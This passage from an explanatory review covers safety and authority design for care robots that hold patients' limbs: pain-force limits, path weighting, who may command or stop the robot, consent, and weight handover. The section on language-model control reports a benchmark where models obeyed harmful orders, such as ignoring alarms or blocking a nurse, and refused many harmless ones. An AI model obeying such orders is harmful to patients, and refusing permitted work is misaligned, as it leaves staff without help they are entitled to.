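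The formula applies when the body part can move away as the robot hits it. If something pins the body part in place, it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and the term 1/m_H becomes zero. ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms. For a hypothetical robot with a mass of 4 kilograms, pinning the forearm lowers the permitted speed by 42 per cent. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's speed calculation does not explicitly cover pinned body parts, and they recommend the stricter version for them. A patient's arm between a robot and a mattress is nearly pinned, though the mattress gives a little.

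### Do the limits hold for patients?

Engineers use pain limits on the assumption that pain comes before injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state this assumption openly in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, which reports tests on 90 Korean men. Behrens and colleagues' first tests on arms and legs give it some support, as they indicated that it takes much less force to cause pain than injury. A robot that stays below the pain threshold therefore has a safety margin, at least with a healthy person.

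With a frail patient, the margin may be smaller or absent. Thin, dry or swollen skin can tear under a push that hardly hurts. The experiments did not measure this because they tested sturdier people. For example, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men.

If a sedated patient's tissue is healthy, the published limits are a reasonable starting point for a brief bump. But every volunteer in Behrens's tests could end the contact by pressing a switch or speaking up, and a sedated patient can do neither. A patient with a numb foot may be awake and still not notice that an edge has been pressing on his heel, so a robot that relies on patients to complain protects neither of them.

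How long the pressure lasts matters for everyone. In the volunteer test, pushing two centimetres into a thigh at one millimetre per second takes 20 seconds, and the load ends as soon as it hurts. The leg holder in the invented example has to hold for ten minutes. Pressure ulcers develop because steady pressure cuts off the blood supply, often without pain at first, so a pain threshold that volunteers reached within seconds is of little use for predicting them.

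Even for healthy people, the limits are less protective than they sound. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) describes impact tests on 37 people and uses the 75th percentile of their pain thresholds as the representative value. About three quarters of such a group would therefore feel pain at or below that force. The results differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which had used different contact conditions.

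*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) called for accepted limits on the forces at the skin and joints, noting that illness can change how people perceive pain and that patients in rehabilitation robots undergo long, repeated loading. Developers of care robots still borrow older limits. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), a set of test tasks such as scrubbing a forearm or an abdomen, compares a robot's peak force with Behrens's pain limits of 100 newtons for the forearm and 60 for the abdomen. According to the paper, the benchmark's measures describe physical contact and are not clinically validated.

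The published limits are therefore best used as an upper bound for brief, accidental contact with healthy tissue. Nobody has measured equivalent limits for holding a frail, sedated or numb patient. Applying a safety factor to the published limits would make them stricter, but its size would be a guess.

### How people react to a robot's touch

A push far below any pain limit can still be unwelcome. *The persuasive power of robot touch* summarises the results of a 2011 experiment in which Chen, King, Thomaz and Kemp had volunteers lie in bed like hospital patients while a mechanical-looking robot wiped their arms with a towel. The volunteers found the touch more enjoyable and more necessary when its purpose was cleaning than when it had no clear purpose. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose whenever the robot touched them. Photographs show some of them smiling and others looking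 sceptical or fearful.

Surprisingly, the volunteers were more aroused and rejected the touch more strongly when the robot announced it beforehand, for example with "I am going to rub your arm". This is weak evidence against the Oldenburg trainee's wish to be able to warn her patient. The volunteers were alert, had agreed to take part in a robot study, and heard the warning from the robot itself, whereas a confused patient could hear about the robot's arm from a nurse she knows.

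More recent studies have included older people. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid robot touched older people while guiding them on a walk. Average ratings ranged from 4.50 to 4.96 out of 5 for safety and from 3.50 to 4.54 for comfort. Many participants enjoyed the study, but one wrote that robots expressing human emotions are "extremely unpleasant". The participants were able to walk away from the robot, so their ratings may be higher than those of patients who are confined to bed.

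Recruitment is another reason for caution. *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which a robot with a soft gripper swept a towel along the arms of 106 people aged 18 to 89. They were visiting the opening of a robotics centre at Stanford and volunteered after hearing about the demonstration, so they were probably more curious about robots than the average patient.

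In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of them with disabilities or limited mobility, where they would accept a robot's touch across 37 regions of the body. For practical help, they most often accepted touch on the arms, hands and back, and seldom on the buttocks or genitals, which are included in washing a bedridden patient. The answers concern imagined touch, and Madan and colleagues warn that people may feel differently once a robot touches them.

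### Forbidding some paths and ranking the rest

Planning software can represent all this in two main ways. The first is a hard constraint, which forbids a movement outright. The review *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (2023) gives examples such as limits on speed and energy, safety zones and minimum distances. A limit on contact force can also be a hard constraint, requiring the measured force to stay below a maximum at every moment. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that such a guarantee is only as good as the models of contact and injury behind it. If the maximum is based on healthy workers, the software will reliably enforce the wrong limit for a frail patient.

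Hard constraints suit movements that no advantage could justify, such as crossing a drip line or pressing on an open wound. If engineers add too many, the robot may have no permitted movement left, so they treat other drawbacks as penalties. The software scores each permitted path on every drawback, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that drawback matters, and adds the results. It picks the path with the lowest total.

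Planning a movement with weighted criteria allows trade-offs, which is sometimes a fault. If speed has a large enough weight, the robot can choose a path that passes unpleasantly close to the patient's face to save a few seconds.

Madan and colleagues avoid such trade-offs by ranking the robot's aims. Their robot washes a person in bed and may touch several parts of the body at once, so easing the pressure on the shoulder can increase it on the belly. The software follows a strict order, pursuing each aim only as far as it does not interfere with those above it. The system depends on the person being able to say where it hurts. If they say "my stomach hurts a bit", the software slightly lowers the force limit for the abdomen. The robot then pulls back while the software tests new orders in a simulation, and continues with the best one. Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried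 the system, and seven preferred it to a simpler method that reorders the aims whenever the robot exceeds a limit.

The ranking still needs a comfort limit for each part of the body, and Madan and colleagues calculate it like this:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × S

The pain limits come from Behrens. S is the number of survey participants who accepted touch on a given body part, divided by the number for the most accepted part. If half as many people accept touch on the abdomen as on the most accepted part (an invented figure), a pain limit of 60 newtons gives a comfort limit of 21 newtons. The survey asked where people would accept touch, but the formula converts their answers into how hard the robot may press, so the result can be mistaken for a measurement. Someone may dislike even a light touch on the abdomen but not mind a firm grip on the arm.

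### Two paths and one weight

In this invented example, the robot arm stands beside the pillow and has to bring its cradle under the calf of the man with the leg wound. The software has discarded every path that crosses his drip line or comes within 30 centimetres of his face. Two collision-free paths remain. Path A swings over the bed and passes 40 centimetres from his face. Path B runs along the nurse's side of the bed, far from his face, but puts the arm between her and the wound for several seconds.

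The software scores each drawback from 0 (no problem) to 10 (barely acceptable). Its developers gave closeness to the face a weight of 2, blocked access a weight of 3 and time a weight of 1.

| Drawback | Weight | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the face | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Blocked access to the wound | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Time taken | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 17 | 21 |

Path A has the lower total, so the robot swings over the bed. If the developers had given closeness to the face a weight of 3, path A would total 23 and path B 22. The robot would then take path B, on the nurse's side, even though nothing in the room had changed.

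The two paths tie when closeness to the face has a weight of 2.8. Defending either choice would require knowing whether that weight should be 2.7 or 2.9, and no experiment on robot touch comes near that precision. The scores are just as uncertain. If a pass at 40 centimetres were rated 9 instead of 6, path B would win even with the original weights. The right weights also vary from patient to patient and from minute to minute. A man watching the robot with interest may not mind the arm above him, while one who has just woken up may panic. Blocked access hardly matters while the nurse is still unpacking the dressing.

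Asking the patient for better numbers would not help much. Madan and colleagues had 11 young volunteers give feedback on a robot's pressure, either in words or as a change in newtons. Ten preferred words, and they found estimating newtons more mentally taxing.

Grubert and colleagues warn against giving soft, context-dependent judgements "an unwarranted sense of precision", and comparing totals of 17 and 21 does that. It is better to repeat the calculation with a range of plausible weights. If the same path wins throughout, the exact weights do not matter and the robot can propose that path. In the example, the winner changes within any range that includes 2.8, so the software has no good basis for choosing. It should then show the nurse both paths, for instance on a preview display, and let her decide.

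## Who may command the robot, and what does approval cover?

Offering the nurse a choice of two paths helps only if the robot can tell her answer apart from everything else people say around the bed. In the invented dressing change, the physician tells the trainee, "Now you'd lift the leg a little higher." The daughter says, "Dad, put your leg down." The patient mutters "stop it" at an itch, and the nurse points to the cradle while she explains the wound. All of this sounds or looks like an instruction to the robot arm, but nobody is addressing it. A minute later the nurse says "a bit lower" in the same tone, and this time she is instructing the arm.

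### A visible record of who is in charge

Grubert and colleagues note that current designs often assume a single active user. In July 2026 they proposed that a robot keep a record, visible to the whole care team, of who is authorised to operate it, what that person may direct and for how long, which approvals are pending, and who can override the robot. In the dressing change, the record might read: "Operator: nurse. Task: hold right leg, until 10.40. Waiting for approval: lower by 5 cm. Stop: anyone."

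To keep the record current, they suggest combining several signals: explicit handover, where people are standing, speaker recognition, gaze direction and assigned roles. They want to avoid both a rigid login procedure and dangerous uncertainty about whose commands the robot should follow. They do not specify which signal should take precedence when two conflict.

They would also show the nurse a preview in augmented reality, using a headset that draws computer images over her view of the room. She would see the planned movement over the patient's body, where the robot will touch him, and where its tracking of him is unreliable. She could then approve, limit, delay or interrupt the movement. In the Oldenburg experiment, the nurse at the bedside had no preview.

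A headset has a drawback here because the patient and his daughter aren't wearing one. Grubert and colleagues accept that ordinary displays can show things like the control mode, and that augmented reality is most useful for information tied to a place, such as a path above the bed. The record of who is in charge would therefore fit better on a screen everyone can see.

This is a position paper without an experiment, so it offers no evidence that such a display prevents mistakes. It does propose four kinds of test:

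- Give the robot ambiguous commands such as "move this aside", and measure how often it identifies the right object and how quickly people correct it.
- Show people plans that are feasible but unsuitable, and measure how many they notice and how long they take to decide.
- Make people switch between instructing, limiting, approving, correcting and interrupting, and check whether they know the current control mode.
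- Change the operator or invalidate the plan in the middle of a task, and measure whether the system attributes commands to the right person, how long the handover takes and whether the team recovers.

Grubert and colleagues also call for long-term studies, because users may pay attention to such displays at first and later ignore them or trust the system too much.

### What exactly did the nurse approve?

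Suppose that the robot displays a plan for the man's leg and the nurse presses "approve". According to Grubert and colleagues, an approval can refer to a path, a contact point, a final position, a level of autonomy (the control mode, in the terms used here) or a limited period of time. In this example, she might have approved any or all of the following:

- **Path:** the cradle comes in from the foot of the bed.
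- **Contact point:** the cradle's upper edge sits 15 centimetres above the heel.
- **Final position:** the heel ends up 20 centimetres above the mattress.
- **Control mode:** the arm follows the plan exactly and makes no corrections of its own.
- **Time:** the arm holds the leg for ten minutes.

If the button is labelled only "approve", the nurse may think she has agreed to just the final position, while the software registers her approval of the path as well. A record reading "approved, 10.28" would not show afterwards which she meant.

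The difference matters as soon as the patient moves. Say the lower edge of the wound is 20 centimetres above his heel, which leaves 5 centimetres between the wound and the cradle. After the nurse approves the plan but before the arm touches him, the man slides 8 centimetres down the bed. If the arm goes to the same place in the room, the cradle's upper edge will now sit 23 centimetres above the heel, 3 centimetres into the wound. Only the contact point has changed from what the nurse approved, while the path, final height, control mode and ten minutes are the same.

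The robot could instead follow the leg by camera and shift the cradle by 8 centimetres. That protects the wound, but it sends the arm along a path nobody has checked, perhaps where the nurse has put her instruments. Either way, the approval no longer matches what the robot is about to do, so it should lapse. The robot should show the new plan and wait for approval. Grubert and colleagues likewise suggest marking a plan for renewed approval when the surroundings change.

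The robot also has to tolerate some movement, because a breathing patient is never still. If every movement of 2 millimetres cancels the approval, the nurse will have to confirm plans constantly and will soon press the button without looking. But if the contact point is 5 centimetres from the wound, the tolerance has to be well below 5 centimetres. A sensible limit depends on what is near the contact point, so it varies between patients. Once the arm is carrying the leg, it must not let go if the approval lapses. What it should do instead is a question of safe stops.

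### Four separate rights

A person might be given any of four separate permissions. Commanding means asking for a movement or task. Approving means permitting a particular plan. Constraining means setting a limit, such as "no higher than this" or "keep away from his knee". Stopping means ending the current movement.

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) concerns robots that send requests to one another, but two of its principles also suit people. A robot does not have to carry out an action just because someone has the right to request it, and authority does not automatically pass from one person to the next. If the nurse lets the trainee direct one step of the dressing change, the trainee can't then let the daughter direct it.

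Commands and approvals make the robot move, while limits and stops mostly hold it back. A hospital can therefore let more people set limits and stop the robot than give it commands or approvals. Removing a limit gives the robot more freedom, so the hospital should be as strict about who may do that as it is about approvals. The patient may tell the robot to stay away from his knee, but he shouldn't be able to cancel a limit that the physician set to protect a fresh skin graft. Limits can also conflict. For example, the physician may want the leg kept high to reduce swelling, while the patient wants it kept low because his hip hurts. The robot should then report the conflict to the nurse and leave the leg where it is, provided that position is safe.

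### Should anyone be able to stop the robot?

The main reason to let anyone stop the robot is that the first person to notice a problem may not be its operator. For example, a daughter watching her father's face may notice a problem before the nurse, who is looking at the wound. An unnecessary stop also usually wastes only a few seconds, whereas an unauthorised start can pull on a drip or an injured leg. And the robot can stop sooner if it doesn't have to identify the person first.

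One objection to a spoken stop command is that it would cause false stops. People at a bedside say things like "the bleeding won't stop", and a robot that freezes each time will annoy the staff until they find a way to disable it. This worry is realistic, since New England nurses cut through cable tethers that got in their way. A physical button or a less common stop word would reduce false stops, but visitors and patients are less likely to know an unusual word.

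Confused patients raise a harder problem. A man with delirium might press stop every time the robot's arm moves, and the nurse could never finish the dressing. She could take the button away, but the arm may be hurting him even though he is confused. It seems better to leave him the stop button and let only the nurse restart the arm. If he keeps stopping it, she can ask a colleague to hold his leg instead, which may well be what he wants.

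Stopping the robot can also do harm. A frozen arm may leave the leg half raised with an instrument in the wound, or block access to a patient who needs resuscitation. This risk is a stronger reason to design carefully what the robot does after a stop than to restrict who may ask for one, because the nurse's own stop could cause the same harm.

A right to stop also does little good if people are afraid to use it. For *Coordinating Clinical Teams*, Taylor, Lee and colleagues (2019) spent three months designing robots with nurses from five American hospitals. They borrowed the idea of "stopping the line" from car factories, where any worker who sees a fault may halt production. Nurses who try to do the same when a physician makes a mistake often face penalties. The participants wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party. For example, a robotic crash cart, which carries resuscitation equipment,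 could guide the team through the procedure, detect when someone skips a safety step or contaminates a sterile area, and tell the physician so the nurse would not have to.

Nurses proposed these ideas, and the robot did not halt any unsafe work in the study. Physicians who ignore nurses may ignore a cart even more readily, especially after a few false alarms. Later projects have tried more modest functions. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes three remotely operated carts, the last of which recommends supplies and gives reminders through drawer lights, speech and alerts. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) compares speech with blinking lights as ways for such a cart to help emergency staff find things.

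Other research also documents the fear that Taylor and colleagues describe. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety* (2026), a review of research on nursing teams, lists rigid hierarchies, fear of punishment and bullying among the things that keep nurses silent. In interviews for *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* (2023), nurses said they had spoken up when they were senior to the other person, but found it burdensome to object to doctors or senior nurses. One compared speaking up about other people's wrongdoing to "meddling".

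A trainee may therefore hesitate to stop a robot that a physician has just told the nurse to use. It would help if stopping took one press and no explanation, and if the ward practised it. A visible record of who pressed stop helps an investigator, but it may deter the people the hospital needs to be willing to stop the robot.

### Consent, refusal and patients who cannot speak

A robot needs the patient's consent to hold his leg, even if the nurse has approved the movement. Her approval covers only whether a particular movement is right at that moment. The patient may accept the robot but object to it moving over his face. If he refuses the robot but accepts the dressing change, a person has to hold the leg.

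That refusal is a real option only if someone is available to take the robot's place. Patients could also come under pressure to accept the robot. In interviews by Nielsen and colleagues about the leg-holding robot PfleKoRo, one nurse expected employers to insist on using an expensive machine. A relative spoke of the time staff would need to explain everything to patients "so that they accept it", which leaves little room for refusal. Asking patients before the robot is at the bedside, and telling them the alternative, would make it easier to refuse.

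Consent given at the start does not cover everything that follows. If the man says "that's enough" halfway through, the robot should stop, even though he agreed ten minutes earlier.

A patient who is awake but cannot speak needs another way to say no. Many people with ALS, which is treated in the Milan department trying out Alter-Ego, lose their speech as the disease progresses. The nurse and the patient can agree on a signal in advance, such as a long blink, a squeeze of the hand or a switch beside the cheek, and test it before the robot's arm moves. A blink works only if the nurse is watching the patient's face, which she cannot do while cleaning a wound. A switch connected to the robot avoids this problem for patients who can still press one.

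Voice control may fail some patients, particularly older ones. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) describes a robot for older adults whose developers gave it a touchscreen instead of speech recognition, because such software is often less accurate with aged voices. The PfleKoRo team required their robot to handle male and female voices and different accents equally well.

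A sedated patient can neither consent nor refuse, so the decision rests on his known wishes and on whoever may lawfully decide for him. During the task, the nurse has to look for signs of distress, such as a grimace, tensed muscles or a rising heart rate. If she sees any, she has to stop the robot until she knows the cause. Because the patient cannot interrupt, it makes sense to approve shorter and smaller movements for him than for someone who can shout. A confused patient who pushes the cradle away may lack the capacity to make a formal decision, but he has still shown that he doesn't want it there now.

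### How can the robot recognise its operator?

The robot needs to identify a person only when that person gives a command or an approval. The four obvious methods of doing so fail in different ways.

| Method | Likely errors | Delay in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | Shows who is near, but not who is speaking or whether she means the robot; people lend badges | Almost none if the robot has already read it; a helper without a badge cannot take over |
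| Voice | Mistakes conversation for a command; misses accents, aged voices or speech through a mask | Short for a single stop word, longer for a full sentence |
| Gaze | The nurse looks at the wound while she gives a command; a glance at the robot may mean nothing | Short, but no help if she has to look away from the patient first |
| Touch control | Accidental presses; does not identify the person by itself | Very short within reach, long if it is across the bed |

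Most of this comparison is based on reasoning, because no study seems to have directly tested all four at a hospital bed. Grubert and colleagues do caution that gaze, head position and gestures are uncertain evidence of what a person intends.

Two experiments measured delays in voice control. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) tested a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A small program on a nearby laptop listens continuously for "stop" and halts the arm without going through the language model that interprets other requests. It stopped the arm in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the arm's last movement. In *HandProxy* (2025), people controlled a virtual hand by voice. The system correctly executed 717 of 781 commands and took 1.66 seconds on average to interpret each one.

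At an illustrative speed of 25 centimetres a second, an arm travels about 5 centimetres in 210 milliseconds and 41 centimetres in 1.66 seconds. Near a patient's face, that difference is enough to justify processing the stop word separately from other speech.

The 20 successful stops are encouraging but few. Even if the true failure rate were 14 per cent, a run of 20 successes would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Xiao and Cossovich also don't report how often ordinary conversation stopped the arm by mistake. A ward would need a button or pedal as well, for when alarms are loud or the patient can't speak.

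A badge combined with a touch control seems the most dependable way to identify someone giving an approval. The badge shows that a nurse is present, and pressing the control shows that she is addressing the robot. However, she needs a free hand or foot to press it, and she may need new gloves if the control is not sterile.

### What happens when a language model takes the orders?

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, let people speak to robots in ordinary sentences. According to *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), nurses could not do this with the delivery robot Moxi. Tests of this technology in care have so far taken place in laboratories and simulations. They show that a robot can misread what a person wants, or understand the request correctly and obey when it shouldn't.

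Robots are misreading spoken instructions less often. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) gave a companion robot nine spoken instructions ten times each in a simulated care home. The robot responded correctly in 84 of 90 trials with a language model and in 44 with a keyword system. The keyword system never recognised that "I feel dizzy" or "My leg hurts" called for a nurse, while the language model recognised this in 19 of 20 trials. The language model's few errors came from ambiguous phrasing that led to plausible but wrong actions.

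Liu and colleagues' standard for a correct response is more worrying. In one exchange, the person says "I feel dizzy", then "And please fetch my heart medicine". The robot passed if it alerted a nurse and went to the medication room for the medicine. But some heart medicines lower blood pressure and can cause dizziness, so a nurse should decide whether this person gets another dose.

Wheelchair users have a similar problem with bystanders, because the microphone picks up a carer's words as well as their own. Xiao and Cossovich's system handled 55 of 60 spoken inputs correctly, including 20 that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. They do not say what the five errors were, which matters because ignoring a request is usually less dangerous than acting on a stray remark. The first author spoke all 60 inputs, and only laboratory members took part in the tests.

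The system's design is more useful than its score. The language model fills in a form stating the object, the destination and the task, but never moves the arm. Rule-based software then checks whether the request is complete, whether the arm has learned the task, whether the object is visible, and whether the speed and reach stay within limits. If something is unclear, the robot asks for clarification. None of these checks identifies the speaker, so a bedside version would need one that does.

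The clearest evidence that language models obey orders they should refuse comes from Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient room and typed 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or to stand in front of a nurse so that she couldn't reach a patient. Another language model judged the responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4 per cent of cases. The median was 23.7 per cent for companies' proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

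Newer models did better, so the average overstates the problem for the latest ones because it includes models from as far back as January 2024. Training on medical texts brought no clear improvement. For the 17 worst models, a written reminder to behave responsibly lowered the mean violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. Caution also led models to refuse harmless orders. They refused 11.9 per cent of these on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from one of the safest families, refused 33.5 per cent.

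The models also had to judge each order without knowing who had given it. They did worse with orders that sounded plausible, such as changing a device's settings, than with openly destructive ones. One order was to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine, which might be correct if it came from the responsible physician but would be outrageous from a visitor. Even a model with excellent language skills couldn't tell which was the case from the words alone, so the software around the model has to supply the speaker's identity and rights.

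Letting the model serve several users does not solve this by itself. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such assistants, reports that they could obey the person with less authority or settle conflicts inconsistently. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for robots in everyday settings, includes a case in which one person has asked for the only pair of scissors and another picks them up. In this case, the robot should point out the conflict and propose a solution. At a bedside, it should take the conflict to the nurse.

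A robot that can refuse orders also raises the question of who may override its refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a nurse robot that ignores a patient's request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. The paper also calls for a chain of command through which the user who gave an order can override the robot's objection. For a bedside robot, that gives the user too much authority. If the daughter orders the arm to move and it refuses, she should not be able to override the refusal by insisting, because that decision should belong to someone with the right to approve the movement.

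### A table of rights for the dressing change

The following division of rights is an invented example for the man with the calf wound. It assumes that he is awake and can make his own decisions, and that the nurse is the authorised operator.

| Person | Command | Approve | Constrain | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Yes, for this task | Yes, each new plan | Yes; may lift her own limits | Yes; only she may restart |
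| Trainee | Only the step the nurse assigns | No | May add limits, not lift them | Yes |
| Physician | Only after taking over command | Only after taking over command | Sets medical limits, which the nurse cannot lift alone | Yes |
| Patient | May ask; the nurse must approve the plan | Consents to or refuses the robot, at any time | Yes, for his own comfort | Yes |
| Relative | No | No | Through the nurse or patient | Yes |

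The physician's row is the most likely to cause an argument, because physicians outrank nurses in most hospitals. The nurse should still keep command, because her hands are beside the wound and she knows where her instruments are. If the physician says "higher", the robot should show the movement as a proposal and wait for the nurse to approve it. If the physician wants to direct the arm herself, she and the nurse first have to transfer command explicitly.

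The trainee's row shows how narrow a delegated right can be. The nurse might let him lower the leg by up to 5 centimetres during the next two minutes. If he asks for 8 centimetres, or asks after three minutes, the robot should refuse and tell the nurse. If he sees the patient wince, he can stop the arm without asking anyone.

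## How should control and weight change hands?

A table of rights goes out of date whenever someone's role changes, which can happen several times during one dressing change. The nurse hands the leg to the robot, which holds it under program control, and later takes it back. She may pass command to a remote operator or let a trainee direct one step, and her shift may end before she has finished.

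*FleetScape* (2026) counts control transitions among the most mentally demanding moments in supervising fleets of drones. It names two typical failures: people who have been less involved are slow to intervene, and mode confusion leaves them surprised by what the system does. With several people around a hospital bed, a handover can also leave nobody in control, two people in control, or a new operator with a plan she has never seen.

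Handing over command and weight separately prevents much of the trouble. The arm should accept no new movement commands while the leg is moving from the nurse's hands to the cradle, and the leg should stay where it is while command passes from one person to another.

### Between the nurse and the robot's program

Before the nurse hands over to the program, she needs to know where the robot arm will hold the leg, for how long, and what it will do afterwards. The program needs a clear view of the leg and an approval that has not expired. She might say "hold here", and the display might show "Holding by plan until 10.40". If she lets go before that message appears, the robot may still be waiting for confirmation, with nobody in control.

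*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how control passes between a human and a machine. At each step, the model compares the expected future cost of human control with that of machine control, including the cost of switching. A human in control hands over only if both sides agree, but can take control back without the machine's agreement. This asymmetry suits command of a bedside robot but not the transfer of weight, because a robot arm holding a patient's leg would drop it if it let go as soon as the nurse took command.

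A person can take control of a robot quickly by touch, but can also lose control without noticing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator in which drivers took full control by turning the wheel with more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a light effort. When they applied less than that for over a second, the automation gradually took over again. If a bedside robot worked the same way, a nurse's two-second pause to look at the drip could cause mode confusion. A robot guided by touch should therefore hold its position when the nurse pauses, and return to its program only when the nurse deliberately presses a control.

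Designers have tried several ways of showing who or what is directing a robot:

- **Touch:** In the remote-control experiment in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), with data from 30 participants, the operator's handle gave a tactile cue when the robot's assistance intervened. A nurse with both hands on a wound would miss such a cue.
- **Icons:** In the headset for the humanoid RHP Friends, Benallegue and colleagues put small icons that show whether the operator currently controls the robot's arms and head. People beside the robot can't see them.
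- **Movement:** Boguslavskii, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *A Shared Autonomous Nursing Robot Assistant with Dynamic Workspace*, had their robot move slightly towards the object it was about to grasp, so that the operator could approve or redirect it. If it could not tell which object the operator meant, it shook its gripper. This works for medicine containers on a shelf, but a shaking gripper is a poor signal beside an injured leg.

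Grubert and colleagues want the display to show whether the robot is acting by itself, waiting for approval, staying within a limit someone has set, having its path changed directly, or moving cautiously because its information is uncertain. They also want it to show how a new command would affect the plan. A sound at each change of mode would let the nurse notice the change without looking up.

### How does a leg's weight pass to a robot?

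Most research on handing things to robots concerns objects. In 2025, Koh and Qureshi knew of no earlier general-purpose method for repositioning people's limbs with a robot arm. Studies of how people pass objects are still a useful guide to what a careful transfer involves.

A handover between two people takes about half a second on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), and the giver loosens their grip in proportion to the share of the load the receiver has taken. The review *Object Handovers* (2020) concludes that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* cites earlier research showing that givers keep gripping briefly after their share of the load has fallen to about zero. The nurse should likewise keep her hands under a patient's leg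 briefly after the robot has taken the weight.

The nurse and robot together must carry the whole load at every moment:

N + R = S

N is the upward force from the nurse, R the upward force from the robot, and S the force needed to keep the leg still. If N + R falls below S, the leg starts to drop.

In this invented example, the man with the calf wound weighs 80 kilograms. David Winter's textbook *Biomechanics and Motor Control of Human Movement* gives a whole leg as 16.1 per cent of body mass, so his leg has a mass of about 12.9 kilograms and weighs 126 newtons. His hip rests on the bed, so the nurse carries only part of that weight. If his knee is straight, the leg's centre of mass is 40 centimetres from the hip and she holds the leg 80 centimetres from the hip, she carries half, or 63 newtons.

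The transfer to the robot then has four steps.

1. **Contact.** The arm brings the cradle up until it touches the calf. The nurse still carries 63 newtons and the robot almost nothing.
2. **Shared holding.** The nurse lets the leg settle into the cradle. When the robot carries 20 newtons, she still carries 43.
3. **Testing the hold.** She lowers her hands slightly, so that the robot carries all 63 newtons, but keeps them just below the leg. For a few seconds she watches whether the leg sinks, slides or turns, and asks the man whether anything hurts.
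4. **Release.** She says "released" and takes her hands away. Only then may the arm make any further movement in the plan.

Suppose she lets go at the second step because she has felt the cradle touch the calf, removing 43 newtons of support at once. If the engineers programmed the arm to behave like a spring that gives one centimetre for every 10 newtons, the leg sinks 4.3 centimetres before the cradle carries it fully, and it may briefly dip up to twice as far because the load came on suddenly. That would hurt, but the cradle would catch the leg. If they programmed the arm to push with a constant 20 newtons, it would not catch the leg. Treated as a rigid bar hinged at the hip, the leg would fall 20 centimetres to the mattress in about a fifth of a second.

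The robot can't prevent this by calculating the load beforehand. In a different set of body measurements, published by Paolo de Leva in 1996, a man's leg is nearly 20 per cent of his body mass, which would raise the load by about a quarter. Swelling and a wet dressing add more. The robot can measure its own share but not the nurse's, so during the transfer it doesn't know how much weight is still to come. Nobody knows the full load until the test in the third step.

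A nurse changing a dressing may well be looking at the wound when she hands something to a robot. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023) recommends that robots allow more time when the giver isn't looking, and reports that most people let go of heavier objects more slowly. The robot also should not hurry her by pulling away. The 2020 review notes that the faster a robot withdraws with an object that a person is still partly holding, the larger the forces between them. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2019), in *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers*, also found that how the robot grasped the object and how fast it withdrew changed these forces, possibly because they affected how safe the object seemed and therefore when people let go.

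### Giving the leg back

To take the leg back, the nurse puts her hands under it and lifts until she carries the 63 newtons. The cradle stays just below to catch the leg if it slips while she checks her grip. She then confirms that she has the leg, and the cradle moves slowly down and away.

Because the robot has been carrying the leg alone, it can use the leg's full weight to calculate how much the nurse has taken. Designers of robots that hand over objects use simpler signals, some of which would be dangerous with a leg. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the robot opened its gripper when a person pulled with 3 newtons, or automatically ten seconds after its request if nobody had pulled hard enough. Three newtons is the weight of about 300 grams, and a nurse may well pull harder than that while removing a sticky dressing. Under the ten-second rule, the robot would drop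 the leg if the nurse was too busy to take it in time.

A rule based on load is safer. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) compares its own method with one such rule, in which the robot releases an object once it senses less than 20 per cent of the weight. For the man's leg, the nurse would have to carry more than 50 of the 63 newtons before the robot let go.

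Even this rule can fail when the load is part of a living person. If the man tenses his thigh and lifts his leg a little, perhaps to help, the load on the cradle falls just as if the nurse had taken it. The robot withdraws, and when he relaxes, nobody is holding the leg. Before withdrawing, the robot should therefore require both a fall in load and a deliberate confirmation from the nurse, for instance with a foot pedal.

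People can already hand objects to a robot smoothly. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) reports a success rate of 98 per cent in the best of four conditions, and successful handovers took 4.9 seconds on average. At that success rate, one leg transfer in fifty would fail. The Oldenburg back-washing experiment included load transfers with a manikin, but the researchers did not measure how the load was divided.

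### How quickly can a person resume control?

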